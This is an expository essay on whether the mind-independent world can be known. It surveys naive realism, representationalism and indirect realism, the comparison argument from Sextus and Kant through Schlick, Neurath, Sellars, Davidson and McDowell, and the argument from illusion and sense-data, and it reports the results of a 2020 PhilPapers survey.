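# Can We Know Reality as It Is Independent of the Mind? Naive Realism, Representationalism and the Limits of Knowledge

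## What it means to have access to a mind-independent world

People learn about the world through their senses and describe it in their own concepts. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can know the world as it is apart from those senses and concepts. The dispute is part of metaphysics (the study of what there is), epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of perception. Some philosophers hold that people directly see the things around them. Others hold that people infer those things from appearances in their own minds, and still others that people know only how things appear to creatures like themselves.

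### From a tomato to a belief about it

Suppose a woman sees a ripe tomato on a kitchen table. The tomato's skin absorbs some wavelengths of daylight and reflects others, and a little of the reflected light enters her eye and forms an image on the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eyeball. These cells convert the light into electrical signals, which travel to a relay in the thalamus and on to the primary visual cortex. *High‐gamma oscillations precede visual steady‐state responses*, a study that used electrodes on the surface of the human brain, found that this part of the cortex responded 60 to 68 milliseconds after the stimulus. Earlier measurements put the delay at the thalamic relay at about 42 milliseconds. Other areas process the signals further, and at some point something looks red and round to her. She comes to believe that there is a tomato on the table.

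People can recognise only a small fraction of the visual information that reaches their eyes. According to Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, the light-sensitive cells make about a billion bits available each second, the optic nerve carries about ten million, and a person can recognise about 40. The step from a billion to ten million is mostly compression, and the heavy losses, on Zhaoping's account, come after the primary visual cortex. People rarely notice these losses because they shift their gaze about three times a second and find each thing clear whenever they look at it. Even with more capacity, vision would still face ambiguity, because the retinal image is flat and different scenes could produce the same one. A small tomato close by, a larger one further off and a painted disc could all look the same.

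The woman's experience depends on every link in a long causal chain that starts with the tomato. If the lighting or something in her retina changes, the tomato will look different even though it is the same. The later links can also occur without the tomato. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated the visual cortex of completely blind people in patterns, and the participants could tell simple shapes and letters apart. The technique still doesn't convey much beyond shapes, letters and the location of objects. Philosophers imagine a perfected version, in which a machine stimulates the cortex of a brain in a vat so precisely that the brain's experiences match the woman's. If such a brain is possible, her experience alone does not settle whether there is a tomato on the table. This worry is traditionally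 described as a "veil of perception" between people and the things outside them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Perception*, 2016).

The chain explains how the woman comes to see something but leaves open what she sees, so it does not follow that she is aware only of the last event in the chain and never of the tomato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price* sets out a further objection from H. H. Price, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Perception* appeared in 1932. Scientific beliefs rest on beliefs that people get from ordinary experience, so nobody can use science to discredit ordinary experience wholesale. Physiologists, for example, learned about retinas by looking at them. A sceptic can reply, without believing the physiology herself, that the people who do believe it have, by their own standards, a reason to question their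 senses.

### Whether such a world exists, and what it is like

Something is mind-independent if it exists, and is the way it is, whether or not anyone perceives it or thinks about it. On the usual view, the moon is mind-independent. A pain is not, and neither is the value of a banknote, which would vanish if everyone stopped believing in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* describes realism about everyday things as two claims. The first is that things such as tables, rocks and the moon exist. The second is that their existence and properties do not depend on anyone's beliefs, language or concepts. Realism still allows for everyday kinds of dependence. A realist can accept that a table is square because a carpenter made it square, and that a tomato may be red partly because growers preferred red ones. Idealists usually agree that tomatoes exist but reject the independence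 claim, holding that ordinary objects depend on minds for their existence or nature.

Whether a mind-independent world exists is a different question from what it is like. In Descartes's example, the sun looks like a small disc, so someone who trusts her eyes too far will be right that it exists but wrong about its size. Similarly, a philosopher may feel sure that something outside her causes her experience of a tomato but doubt that it is red, solid, or even in space. Most parties to the dispute accept that there is a mind-independent world, but disagree about how much of it anyone can know, and how.

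### Three kinds of access

The question of whether the woman has "access" to the tomato conflates at least three questions. The first is whether she sees the tomato itself or only something that stands in for it. The second is whether she knows its properties, such as its shape, its weight, and whether it is still red when the kitchen is dark. The third is whether she can compare her belief with the tomato, without relying on her senses or concepts, to check that the two match.

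Perceiving a thing and knowing about it don't always go together. A walker in fog may see a cow and take it for a boulder, and physicists know the mass of the electron although nobody has ever seen one. Comparing our view of the world with the world itself, from outside that view, is a much stranger demand. Many philosophers who think that people see tomatoes and know a good deal about them also think that nobody could make this comparison, but they disagree about whether that matters.

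How people can perceive mind-independent things and how they can have justified beliefs about them are therefore separate problems, and a philosopher can grant one kind of access while denying the other. An indirect realist may deny that the woman perceives the tomato directly and still maintain that she knows its shape, because she has good grounds to infer it. Perceptual contact also does not guarantee knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the epistemology of perception makes this point against hopes of refuting scepticism with a theory of perception alone. Suppose that seeing a chair and hallucinating one are different mental states, because only the first includes a chair. It does not follow that someone in either state can tell which one she is in. For all the theory implies, both states might entitle her to believe only that she is either seeing a chair or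 hallucinating one.

### Kinds of experience, and senses of "direct"

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for someone to have it. Seeing a red tomato differs in phenomenal character from seeing a green one, and even more from smelling one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) gives the standard classification of experiences by their relation to the world. In a veridical experience, someone perceives a real object and it appears as it is. In an illusion, she perceives a real object but it appears other than it is, as when a white wall looks yellow under a peculiar lamp. In a hallucination, she seems to perceive an object but perceives no such object. These definitions leave open whether anyone has ever had a veridical experience.

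The hallucinations in these debates are more idealized than those that drugs or illness produce, because philosophers stipulate that the subject could not tell them from veridical experiences, however carefully she attended. Most philosophers, though not all, accept that such hallucinations are possible. The common kind claim is that a hallucination of this sort would be fundamentally the same kind of event as the veridical experience it matches. Disjunctivists deny this and hold that the two experiences differ in nature, even though the subject cannot tell them apart.

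"Direct" is a more ambiguous word, and writers often fail to say which sense they mean. Usually, someone perceives a thing directly if she perceives it without being aware of some other, more immediate thing. A homeowner who comes back to a broken window and a missing television perceives the burglary only indirectly. "Direct" can also mean uninferred. The woman in the kitchen sees the tomato and believes it is there without reasoning her way to that belief. Epistemologists have a stricter version of this sense, on which her belief has a justification that does not rest on her justification for believing anything else. In a more ambitious sense, perception is direct if the object itself is part of the experience, so she could not have had that very experience without that tomato.

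Perception can be direct in one of these senses but not in another, so two people who both call it direct may still disagree substantially about what it is. Some philosophers believe that the woman is immediately aware of a sense-datum, an object, usually taken to be mental, that really has the redness and roundness that appear to her. They must deny that she perceives the tomato without an intermediary, but they can agree that she makes no conscious inference. Most representationalists, who understand her experience as a representation of the tomato, accept that she is aware of no intermediary but deny that the tomato is part of the experience.

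### Shape and colour

John Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), thought that the tomato's redness and roundness, which we have so far treated alike, were very different. Primary qualities are solidity, size, shape, number, and motion or rest. A body keeps these through any change. However many times we divide a grain of wheat, every piece, even one too small to see, still has some size and shape. Secondary qualities, such as colours, sounds and tastes, are powers to produce sensations in perceivers, and a body has these powers because of the size, shape and motion of its minute parts. According to Locke, the woman's experience of the tomato as round resembles something in the tomato, but her experience of it as red resembles nothing there and is reliably caused by the tomato's texture.

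Locke observed that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. The water cannot be both, so he argued that the felt warmth and cold must be effects on the hands, which were in different states beforehand. He thought shape never behaves this way, since nothing feels like a cube to one hand and a globe to the other. He also argued from the example of a fire, which warms a person at one distance and hurts closer up. Nobody thinks the pain is in the fire, and Locke asked why anyone should think the warmth is.

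The contrast between shape and colour is less clear than this suggests. A round penny looks elliptical from an angle, and George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish idealist, used such variation to argue that shape depends on perceivers as much as colour does. Defenders of Locke reply that shape has a better claim to be in the object because both sight and touch give access to it, and because scientists explain why things look coloured by the arrangement and motion of their parts, without supposing that the parts have colours like those in experience. Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, describes Locke's ten or so pages as the most influential discussion of the distinction in the history of philosophy. Wilson also recalls John Mackie's remark in 1976 that philosophers widely believed Locke was wrong on the subject, whatever Locke had said. If something like the distinction survives,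 people might know a tomato's shape as it is, but its colour only as an effect on creatures with eyes like theirs.

### The main positions

Indirect realists hold that we perceive mind-independent things only by being aware of inner appearances. Naive realists hold that mind-independent objects are themselves constituents of veridical experience, while representationalists think that to have an experience is to represent the world, accurately or inaccurately, as being some way. Naive realists and most representationalists count as direct realists because they deny that we perceive objects by way of something more immediate. Idealists hold that the objects we perceive depend on minds. Immanuel Kant defended transcendental idealism, the view that we know things only as they appear under the forms of human sensibility, space and time, and not as they are in themselves. Others believe that we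 can know the structure of the world, the pattern of relations among things, but not the intrinsic properties things have apart from those relations. Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson questioned in different ways whether the idea of a standpoint outside all concepts makes sense. Sceptics deny that we have knowledge of the external world.

"Representationalism" today usually means the view just described, also known as intentionalism, but in older usage it could mean indirect realism, also called representative realism. The two are easy to confuse because both involve something inner. Sense-data are inner stand-ins for objects, and they are supposed to have the very colours and shapes that the woman seems to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *sense data* entry, an experience that represents a red, round tomato need not itself be red or round. Similarly, the word "red"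 need not be written in red ink. "Naive realism" has changed its meaning too. Price used it for a theory on which the sense-data of sight and touch are parts of the surfaces of objects, and few of today's naive realists would recognise that theory as their own.

### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, polled professional philosophers in October and November 2020. The organisers invited 7,685 people, most of them at departments in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. The table lists the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer, taken from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Qualia theory, one of the answers to the second question, is the view that experiences have intrinsic qualities that represent nothing and account for what the experiences are like.

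| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| External world (N = 1,764) | Non-sceptical realism | 79.5% |
| | Idealism | 6.6% |
| | Scepticism | 5.4% |
| | Other, or more than one answer | 11.6% |
| Perceptual experience (N = 1,323) | Representationalism | 39% |
| | Disjunctivism | 16% |
| | Qualia theory | 15% |
| | Sense-datum theory | 5% |
| | Other, or more than one answer | 33% |

Respondents who endorsed more than one answer are counted under each of them and again in the last row for that question, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers finished the survey, and those who did may not be typical. Even so, the difference between the two questions is large. Only 21 respondents skipped the question about the external world or felt too unfamiliar with it to answer, compared with 462 for the question about perceptual experience. Of those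 who did answer the question about perceptual experience, 28% chose something other than the four theories on offer, including 23 who wrote in "direct realism". The big majority for non-sceptical realism does not amount to agreement about how people know the world, because a naive realist, a representationalist, an indirect realist and someone who thinks that we know only the world's structure could all have chosen that answer.

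## The comparison argument: can a belief be checked against the world itself?

A woman who believes there is a tomato on the kitchen table can check by looking again, picking it up or asking a friend to look. Each check gives her another perception or belief, which may or may not agree with the first. According to an old argument, which philosophers call the comparison argument, checking can never do more than this, because nobody can compare a belief with the world itself. In the version below, a cognition is any state in which someone perceives or thinks about something.

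1. A belief is true if and only if it agrees with its object, the part of the world that it is about.
2. To know that a belief is true, a person must therefore know that it agrees with its object.
3. To know this, she must compare the belief with the object.
4. The object is available to her only through some further cognition of it.
5. So she only ever compares one cognition with another.
6. Agreement between cognitions does not show that either of them agrees with the object.
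7. So nobody can know that any belief is true.

Premise 1 is the correspondence theory of truth in its simplest form. Sceptics who appeal to dreams or brains in vats have to describe a situation in which most of our beliefs would be false. The comparison argument relies only on what checking a belief involves, and if it works, it undermines carefully formed beliefs as well as careless ones.

### From a portrait of Socrates to Kant's courtroom

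Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who lived around AD 200, made the point with a portrait in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Someone who has never met Socrates cannot tell whether a picture of him is a good likeness. Sextus thought the intellect is in the same position. It has access only to how things affect the senses, and these effects differ from the things themselves, just as the sweetness someone tastes differs from the honey. Since the intellect has no direct access to the things, it cannot judge whether the effects resemble them.

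Kant set out the argument in his logic lectures, and it appears in the *Jäsche Logic*, the handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled for him in 1800. Truth is commonly defined as the agreement of a cognition with its object. To check that agreement I would have to compare the two, but I can do so only by cognising the object. Since "the object is outside me, the cognition in me", I can judge only whether my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object. Kant says the ancients called this kind of circle a *diallelus*. The sceptics compared it to a man who makes a statement in court and calls a witness nobody knows, who then tries to establish his own credibility by insisting that the man who called him is honest.

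Vanzo's *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument* traces the passage to the entry "Dialéle" in Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*, where Johann Heinrich Samuel Formey explained the term with the same example. Vanzo concedes that the *Jäsche Logic* is not a very reliable guide to Kant's mature thought, but a transcript of lectures Kant gave just after finishing the *Critique of Pure Reason* contains the argument in the same terms. Kant's text does not explain why the second cognition should be no more trustworthy than the first, so Vanzo supplies a reason on his behalf. The senses inform us about particular objects only when we make a judgement by applying concepts to what we sense. Any such judgement might be mistaken, because we might be dreaming or might misjudge what we see. The judgement we use as a check therefore needs checking as much as the first one.

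Philosophers who found the reasoning valid have responded to it in different ways. Sextus accepted the sceptical conclusion. Hilary Putnam gave up premise 1 to avoid it. Berkeley rejected the assumption that the objects are mind-independent, since nobody needs to get outside her own mind to reach an object that depends on minds. Many scholars have taken Kant to be rejecting the correspondence theory, as Putnam did. Vanzo counts at least eleven sentences from 1781 onwards in which Kant describes truth as the agreement of a cognition with its object, and concludes that Kant's answer was closer to Berkeley's. On this reading, comparison is impossible only for someone who takes objects in space to be things in themselves, which Kant denied.

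### The Vienna Circle and the guidebook

Members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and social scientists who met between the wars, disagreed about this argument. According to *Neurath Contra Schlick* (Rutte, 1991), the exchange took place in the journals *Erkenntnis* and *Analysis* in 1934 and 1935. It concerned protocol sentences, the records of observation against which scientists test their theories. Otto Neurath, a sociologist and economist, thought that a protocol sentence was a sentence like any other. It records that a certain person observed something at a certain time and place, and scientists may reject it if it conflicts with enough of what they already accept. "There is no court of appeal outside the totality of sentences," he wrote. He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never put into dry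 dock.

Moritz Schlick, who had founded the Circle, replied to this view in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934). He agreed that protocol sentences are fallible, since an observer can misdescribe what she saw, a printer can introduce a mistake, and the observation itself may turn out to have been a hallucination. But he thought that if we test sentences only against other sentences, truth can consist only in their not contradicting one another, and a fairy tale can pass that test. He imagined setting such a tale on a distant star, where nobody could make an observation that conflicted with it. He added that he did not even need the star, because if consistency is all that matters, he could demand that everyone else adapt their descriptions of the world to his story. Many systems of sentences are each free of contradiction but incompatible with one another, so we cannot use consistency to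 tell which is true.

Carl Hempel, a younger philosopher who sided with Neurath, answered in *Analysis* in 1935 that the consistent system we call true is the one that people, especially the scientists of our culture, have in fact adopted. This does single out a system, but to learn which one it is, we must read scientists' books or listen to them, and so rely on observation after all. If Hempel replies that we only acquire more sentences this way, about what scientists accept, we need a reason to prefer those sentences to others that contradict them.

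Schlick thought that some sentences touch the facts directly. He called them *Konstatierungen*, which translators render as "confirmations" or "affirmations", and one of his examples was "Here yellow borders on blue". He held that words such as "here" and "this" have a meaning only together with an act of pointing. A person can therefore understand the sentence only by attending to what it is about, and in doing so she finds out whether it is true. For other sentences about the world, understanding and verifying are separate steps. Schlick was so sure of these momentary observations that he imagined exclaiming "What I see, I see!" and keeping his own even if every book and teacher contradicted them.

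Schlick claimed this certainty for the *Konstatierung*, but nobody can write one down, because "here" and "now" lose their meaning on the page. The written version, that M. S. perceived blue at a certain place on a certain day in April 1934, is already a hypothesis, and Schlick admitted that scientists cannot build anything on observations that vanish as soon as they are made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, Neurath condemned the idea as metaphysics, and Rudolf Carnap objected that Schlick needed to explain how to translate such sentences into the language of physics. If I cannot be wrong about "here now blue" as long as I understand it, it is also hard to see how I could learn much from the sentence about a mind-independent thing, since I can be wrong about such things.

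Schlick made his case better with an example in "Facts and Propositions", a short paper of 1935. He described comparing a sentence in his Baedeker, a travel guide, with the cathedral it was about. The sentence gave the number of spires, and he checked it by looking. According to Lewis's account of the quarrel in *Hidden Agendas* (1991), Schlick's opponents allegedly found a "detestable metaphysics" in this, while Schlick saw no reason not to settle the matter by standing in front of the cathedral with his guidebook.

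An ally of Neurath can say instead that looking led Schlick to accept the sentence "This cathedral has two spires", which he then matched with the sentence in the book. Schlick himself had described verification in much the same way in 1910. His example was Neptune, which Johann Galle saw in 1846 when he pointed a telescope at the place where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that there must be an unknown planet. According to Schlick, Galle verified the prediction because the judgement he formed at the telescope was identical with Le Verrier's. Lewis objects that verification was supposed to establish that a judgement fits the facts, yet Schlick accepted Galle's judgement as true without any verification.

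Müller, in *Ich sehe was, was du nicht siehst* ("I spy with my little eye"), shows how much we take for granted when we count towers. He imagines that Schlick was in Salerno, where a colonnade joins the cathedral to a bell tower beside it. Two visitors might disagree about whether the cathedral "has" that tower, or even about whether the church is a cathedral, which depends on whether a bishop ever had his seat there. If one of them suspects that a third tower is hidden behind the first, they can walk round the building together. If they still disagree about the number afterwards, each will begin to wonder what the other means by "two".

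Neurath was right that looking at the cathedral does not give the visitors a result free of concepts, since they need the concept of a tower to count towers. But to settle the dispute about the hidden tower they have to walk round the building, and rereading the sentences they already accept would not settle it. Describing the check as a match between sentences leaves out why Schlick was entitled to the second sentence. If looking merely caused him to accept it, as a blow to the head might have done, then looking gave him no better reason to trust the guidebook than the blow would have.

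### Can an experience be a reason for a belief?

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars took up this problem in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), where he discussed *Konstatierungen* by name. He attacked what he called "the given", something that a person supposedly knows just by having an experience, without having to know anything else, and that can then justify her other beliefs. Sellars argued that philosophers who believed in it were committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

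- Sensing a red patch is enough for knowing, without any inference, that the patch is red.
- People do not have to learn how to sense things.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is red, because this involves classifying it.

If the first two claims are true, people can know that something is red without having learned anything, which contradicts the third. Sellars rejected the first. A bare sensation is an event, like an itch, and isn't already classified as "red". An experience that involves no classification supports "That is red" no better than "That is green". If the experience does involve classification, the person is relying on something she has learned, so the experience can't be a starting point that presupposes nothing.

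Sellars argued that even a more cautious claim, such as "That looks green to me", depends on some knowledge of how things are. In his example, John works in a tie shop when electric light is new. He calls a tie green, and a friend takes it out into the daylight to show him that it is blue. John eventually learns to say, inside the shop, that the tie looks green. To say this and mean it, he must already know what it is for a tie to be green and in what light people can tell. Sellars also held that someone who reports "This is green" expresses knowledge only if her reports are a reliable sign of green things and she knows that they are. He still thought that observers report what they see without inferring it, but that they can do so only because they know many other things.

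Donald Davidson drew a more radical conclusion in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983). "Nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief," he wrote. A reason supports a belief by entailing it or making it more likely to be true, and Davidson thought that only something that can itself be true or false could do that. Sensations are neither true nor false, so on his view they can cause a belief but cannot justify one. If someone treats her sensation as evidence, her belief that she has the sensation is what justifies her conclusion. To compare her beliefs with reality, she would have to get outside her own skin, which Davidson thought impossible. His attack on sensory evidence extended his earlier rejection of the idea that conceptual schemes organise raw, uninterpreted content.

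Davidson agreed with almost every step of the comparison argument but was not a sceptic. His slogan was "correspondence without confrontation". He asked how anyone could work out what a complete stranger believes. An interpreter who doesn't know the language has to notice what regularly prompts the stranger to agree to a sentence and, in the simplest cases, take the sentence to be about that. If tomatoes prompt the stranger to say a certain word, the word probably means "tomato". Davidson inferred that nobody could have mostly false beliefs about the everyday things around her, because beliefs with other causes would have been about other things. He thought that since beliefs are by their nature mostly true, a belief's fit with a person's other beliefs gives her a reason to hold it.

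This reasoning does not rule out widespread perceptual error. A brain moved into a vat last night would still mean tomatoes by "tomato", because it learned the word from real tomatoes, but it would be wrong about nearly everything it now seemed to see. Davidson also moves quickly from the claim that a reason must have content, meaning that it presents things as being a certain way, to the claim that a reason must be a belief. The first claim is plausible, but the second does not follow from it.

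John McDowell pressed this point in *Mind and World* (1994). He thought that philosophers kept swinging between two unsatisfactory positions. If experience only causes beliefs, as Davidson held, then thinking has no rational contact with anything outside it, which McDowell compared to "frictionless spinning in a void". To avoid this, philosophers fall back on the given, but that explains at most why we cannot be blamed for our beliefs. In the same way, someone blown by the wind into a forbidden garden has an excuse for being there but no justification.

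McDowell responded by denying that experience comes before concepts. When the woman sees that there is a tomato on the table, her seeing already involves concepts, although she does not decide to apply them. She takes in that there is a tomato on the table, which is the same thing she may go on to judge and, if nothing is misleading her, a fact. On this view, her experience is open to the world and can give her a reason for a belief, but it is not itself a belief. Experience and belief can even conflict, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them and believes that they are equal.

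Critics doubted that the content of experience is entirely conceptual. Gareth Evans, whose work McDowell was answering, had asked whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. McDowell replied that someone looking at a sample can think of it as "that shade", and that she has a concept if she can keep the shade in mind even briefly after the sample is gone. His opponents objected that she can think of "that shade" only because the shade already appears to her in a definite way, so the concept cannot explain the appearance. They also pointed out that infants and many animals see things without having concepts in McDowell's demanding sense. In 2008 McDowell gave up the idea that an experience has the sort of content that a whole sentence expresses, but he still held that its content is conceptual. Even if he was wrong about that, the illusion shows that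 an experience can present things as being a certain way without being a belief, and Davidson gave no reason why such an experience could not support a belief.

### Testing the premises

Putnam responded by giving up premise 1, but that premise is about what truth is, while the difficulty is about how to recognise it. In a discussion of Kant, Vanzo (2008), in *A Correspondence Theory of Objects?*, illustrates the difference with hats. Even if all philosophers and nobody else wore red hats, "wearing a red hat" would not explain what it means to be a philosopher. In the same way, a reliable test for true beliefs need not tell us what their truth consists in, and lacking such a test would not show that we had misunderstood what truth is. Replacing correspondence with coherence doesn't remove the difficulty either. To find out whether a belief coheres with all my others, I must form beliefs about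 what my other beliefs are, and I can check these only against further beliefs.

Much of premise 3's appeal comes from Sextus's portrait. A painter who wants to know whether a portrait is a good likeness has to look at both the canvas and the sitter. A belief is not a likeness in this sense. Lewis reports Schlick's observation that a judgement no more pictures what it is about than a musical note pictures a tone. The belief that the tomato is ripe is true if and only if the tomato is ripe, so to check the belief, the woman has to find out whether the tomato is ripe. She does this by examining the tomato, and doesn't need to examine her belief as well. If "comparing" means only this, premise 3 is true, and people make such comparisons all the time.

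The step from premise 4 to statement 5 is the weakest in the argument. Schlick, in *Weltall und Menschengeist* ("The Universe and the Human Mind"), described how easily philosophers take it. Light from a distant galaxy may travel for a hundred million years before it alters an astronomer's photographic plate, and a philosopher who reflects on this comes to think that we are given only the final picture and construct the universe from it. But, as with the tomato, a long causal chain does not show that we are aware only of its last link. Premise 4, that people know objects by means of cognitions, is close to a truism. It does not follow that they know only the cognitions, just as someone who cuts bread with a knife does not cut the knife. Statement 5 supports scepticism only if people know nothing except their cognitions, and that needs a separate argument that what we perceive is always something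 inner.

Premise 6 is partly true, and Kant's courtroom helps show how far. Suppose that one of ten people committed a burglary, that there is no reason to suspect any one of them more than another, and that two witnesses who have never spoken to each other name the same person. If the witnesses are only guessing, the probability that this person is guilty remains 10%. Now suppose that each witness has a 30% chance of naming the burglar and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Their agreement raises the probability to about 62%, and a third witness who independently names the same person raises it to about 86%, although no single witness was likely to be right.

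Agreement can therefore make modest evidence much stronger, but it cannot turn guesses into evidence. Kant seems to have held a similar view. He regarded the philosophy of Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the generation before him, as a model of systematic order but thought it contained false principles and fallacious proofs. As Vanzo reads him, the fact that judgements form a system gives us a reason to believe them only if we have independent reasons to believe some of them. The comparison argument does not address whether perceptions have any credibility of their own, before other perceptions back them up.

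Even if the woman could not show that her belief is true, she might still know that there is a tomato on the table. A small child who sees a dog knows that a dog is there, even if she has never asked whether her eyesight is reliable. Since the 1970s, Alvin Goldman and other philosophers have defended this view by arguing that justification or knowledge depends on forming beliefs in reliable ways, whether or not the believer can prove that they are reliable. If knowing something always required knowing that one knows it, it would also require knowing that one knows that one knows it, and so on without end. Sellars would have resisted the example, since he thought that an observer must know that her reports are reliable. The sceptic will add that an adult who has begun to wonder about her eyesight wants more than the child has. She can say that she knows about the tomato if her eyes are reliable,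 but to show that they are reliable she will have to use her eyes again. Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity.

One claim survives all these objections, which is that nobody ever checks a belief without using some form of cognition. Galle needed his eyes and the concept of a planet, and the visitors at Salerno needed their eyes and the concept of a tower. But this is equally true of people who are right and people who are wrong, so it is no reason to doubt a particular belief unless there is some further reason to think that human senses and concepts distort what people learn through them.

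## Indirect realism: the world inferred from inner appearances

Indirect realists argue that people perceive only what is in their own minds. The comparison argument did not show this, and their separate argument for it starts from the fact that things sometimes look different from how they are. They are not sceptics, though, because they believe that mind-independent things cause the appearances in our minds, and that we can learn a good deal about those things by reasoning from the appearances back to their causes.

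### From Descartes's sun to Price's tomato

Descartes came to the view partly by thinking about the sun, which looks like a small disc. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected the suggestion that this experience matches a real property of the sun, that of looking small from here, because he could have the same experience in a vivid dream, with no sun in front of him. He concluded that the appearance must be entirely in his mind. Locke used the word "idea" for whatever the mind is immediately aware of, and compared the mind to a dark closet with a few openings that let in likenesses of the things outside. He also raised the difficulty of how the mind can know that its ideas agree with the things themselves if it "perceives nothing but its own ideas".

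Bertrand Russell began *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with a table whose colour varies with the light and whose shape varies with the viewer's position. He called the things we are immediately aware of "sense-data". In 1932, H. H. Price wrote that when he saw a tomato, he could doubt whether it was a tomato or a piece of painted wax, but not that something red and round was present to him. Price thought that we take the tomato itself for granted and do not infer it. Frank Jackson and Howard Robinson defended sense-data in books published in 1977 and 1994, when most philosophers had given them up, though Jackson later gave them up too.

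Some arguments for indirect realism are weak. A star may have exploded by the time an astronomer sees it, and some people conclude that she must be seeing something else, which exists now, in her mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* replies that perceiving takes time, so we see everything as it was earlier, and a star need not still exist when we see it.

### A white wall that looks yellow

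The argument from illusion has had much more influence. Suppose a white wall looks yellow to a woman under a peculiar lamp.

1. It appears to her that something is yellow, but the wall is not yellow.
2. If it appears to someone that something has a quality such as a colour or shape, then she is aware of something that really has that quality.
3. So she is aware of something yellow.
4. The wall is white, so this yellow thing is not the wall.
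5. So she is not directly aware of the wall.
6. Experiences in which things look as they are have the same nature as experiences in which they look otherwise.
7. So she is not directly aware of the wall even when it looks white, and nobody is ever directly aware of an ordinary object.

Step 4 relies on Leibniz's law: if one thing has a property that another lacks, they are two things. In support of premise 6, Price, Broad and A. J. Ayer pointed out that illusions can change gradually into accurate experiences. If someone slowly adjusts the lamp until the wall looks white, the woman never seems to stop seeing one kind of thing and start seeing another. The yellow thing is the sense-datum, and since nothing yellow is found in her eye or brain, most defenders of the argument take it to be mental. A similar argument starts from hallucinations, in which there is no wall to be aware of.

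The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle. Anyone who rejects it can say that the woman is aware only of a white wall, which looks yellow to her.

### Does anything have to be yellow?

In "The Myth of Sense-Data" (1945), Winston Barnes objected that philosophers had moved from saying that the wall appears yellow, which is harmless, to saying that there is a yellow appearance, and had then treated that appearance as a thing with its own properties. The principle is false if we apply it to every way things can look, since, as Paul Snowdon observed, nobody thinks there must be something old whenever someone looks old. Robinson restricted it to sensible qualities such as colour and shape, but he then needed to explain why these differ from age.

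J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who paid close attention to everyday language, attacked the argument in lectures published after his death as *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). He imagined a church camouflaged to look like a barn. We would see a church that looks like a barn, and nobody would be tempted to say that we see an immaterial barn. He also found it unsurprising that a straight stick looks bent in water, since nobody supposes that straight things must look straight in all circumstances.

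Elizabeth Anscombe thought that sense-datum theorists had misunderstood the grammar of verbs such as "see". "The Intentionality of Sensation" (1965) compares "see" with "worship". The Greeks worshipped Zeus, who did not exist, but it would be wrong to conclude that they really worshipped an idea in their minds. Similarly, "She sees something yellow" may describe how things look to her without naming a further thing that she sees. This also helps with the puzzle of the speckled hen, which Gilbert Ryle put to Ayer. A hen can look speckled without looking as if it has any particular number of speckles, but a real object with speckles must have a definite number. If the sense-datum has exactly 48, it has a quality that does not appear to the person aware of it.

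C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, had defended the principle in 1923 as an explanation. When a round penny looks elliptical from an angle, he argued, it is hard to see why it should look elliptical rather than any other shape if nothing elliptical is before the mind. Geometry answers this question, though remarks about grammar do not. A coin tilted 60 degrees from face-on projects an outline about half as tall as it is wide, so its roundness and angle explain why it looks elliptical. An indirect realist needs the same geometry to explain why the sense-datum is elliptical, and so has posited an extra object without explaining anything more about the cause. Broad could reply that he wanted to know what looking elliptical consists in, and not only what causes it. That is a fair question, but a sense-datum is only one possible answer. The elliptical look might instead be a property that the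 coin itself has relative to a point of view. Philosophers also dispute whether tilted coins look elliptical at all.

Some critics of sense-data, known as adverbialists, proposed that someone who seems to see something yellow "senses yellowly", much as a footballer with a beautiful free kick takes free kicks beautifully rather than owning a beautiful object. Jackson showed that such adverbs leave out which colour goes with which shape. Someone who sees a yellow square beside a green circle senses yellowly, greenly, squarely and roundly, but so does someone who sees a green square beside a yellow circle. Sense-data capture the difference because a single sense-datum can be both yellow and square, and any theory that replaces them has to capture it too.

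However, sense-data raise serious problems. If the yellow thing is not physical, it is hard to see how it could be square or to the left of something else, or how it could make the woman's arm move when she reaches for a cup if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

### The missing step

Even if the Phenomenal Principle is true and the woman is aware of something yellow that is not the wall, it does not follow that she is unaware of the wall, because she might be aware of both. French and Walters made this gap between steps 4 and 5 their main objection in *The Invalidity of the Argument from Illusion*, and Gu (2020), in *The Argument from Illusion and the Uniqueness Assumption*, credits Snowdon with noticing it in 1992.

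French and Walters consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could strengthen the Phenomenal Principle so that a person is aware of something white only if something appears white to her. Nothing appears white to the woman, so she would not be aware of the wall. But by the same reasoning, nobody could directly see a square box when another object hides enough of it that nothing looks square. Defenders could instead add a premise that awareness of a sense-datum always excludes awareness of the object. Their reply is the example of a white wall under a sheet of yellow film, where a viewer sees both the film and the wall. French and Walters don't believe illusions work like this, but they point out that the argument doesn't rule it out.

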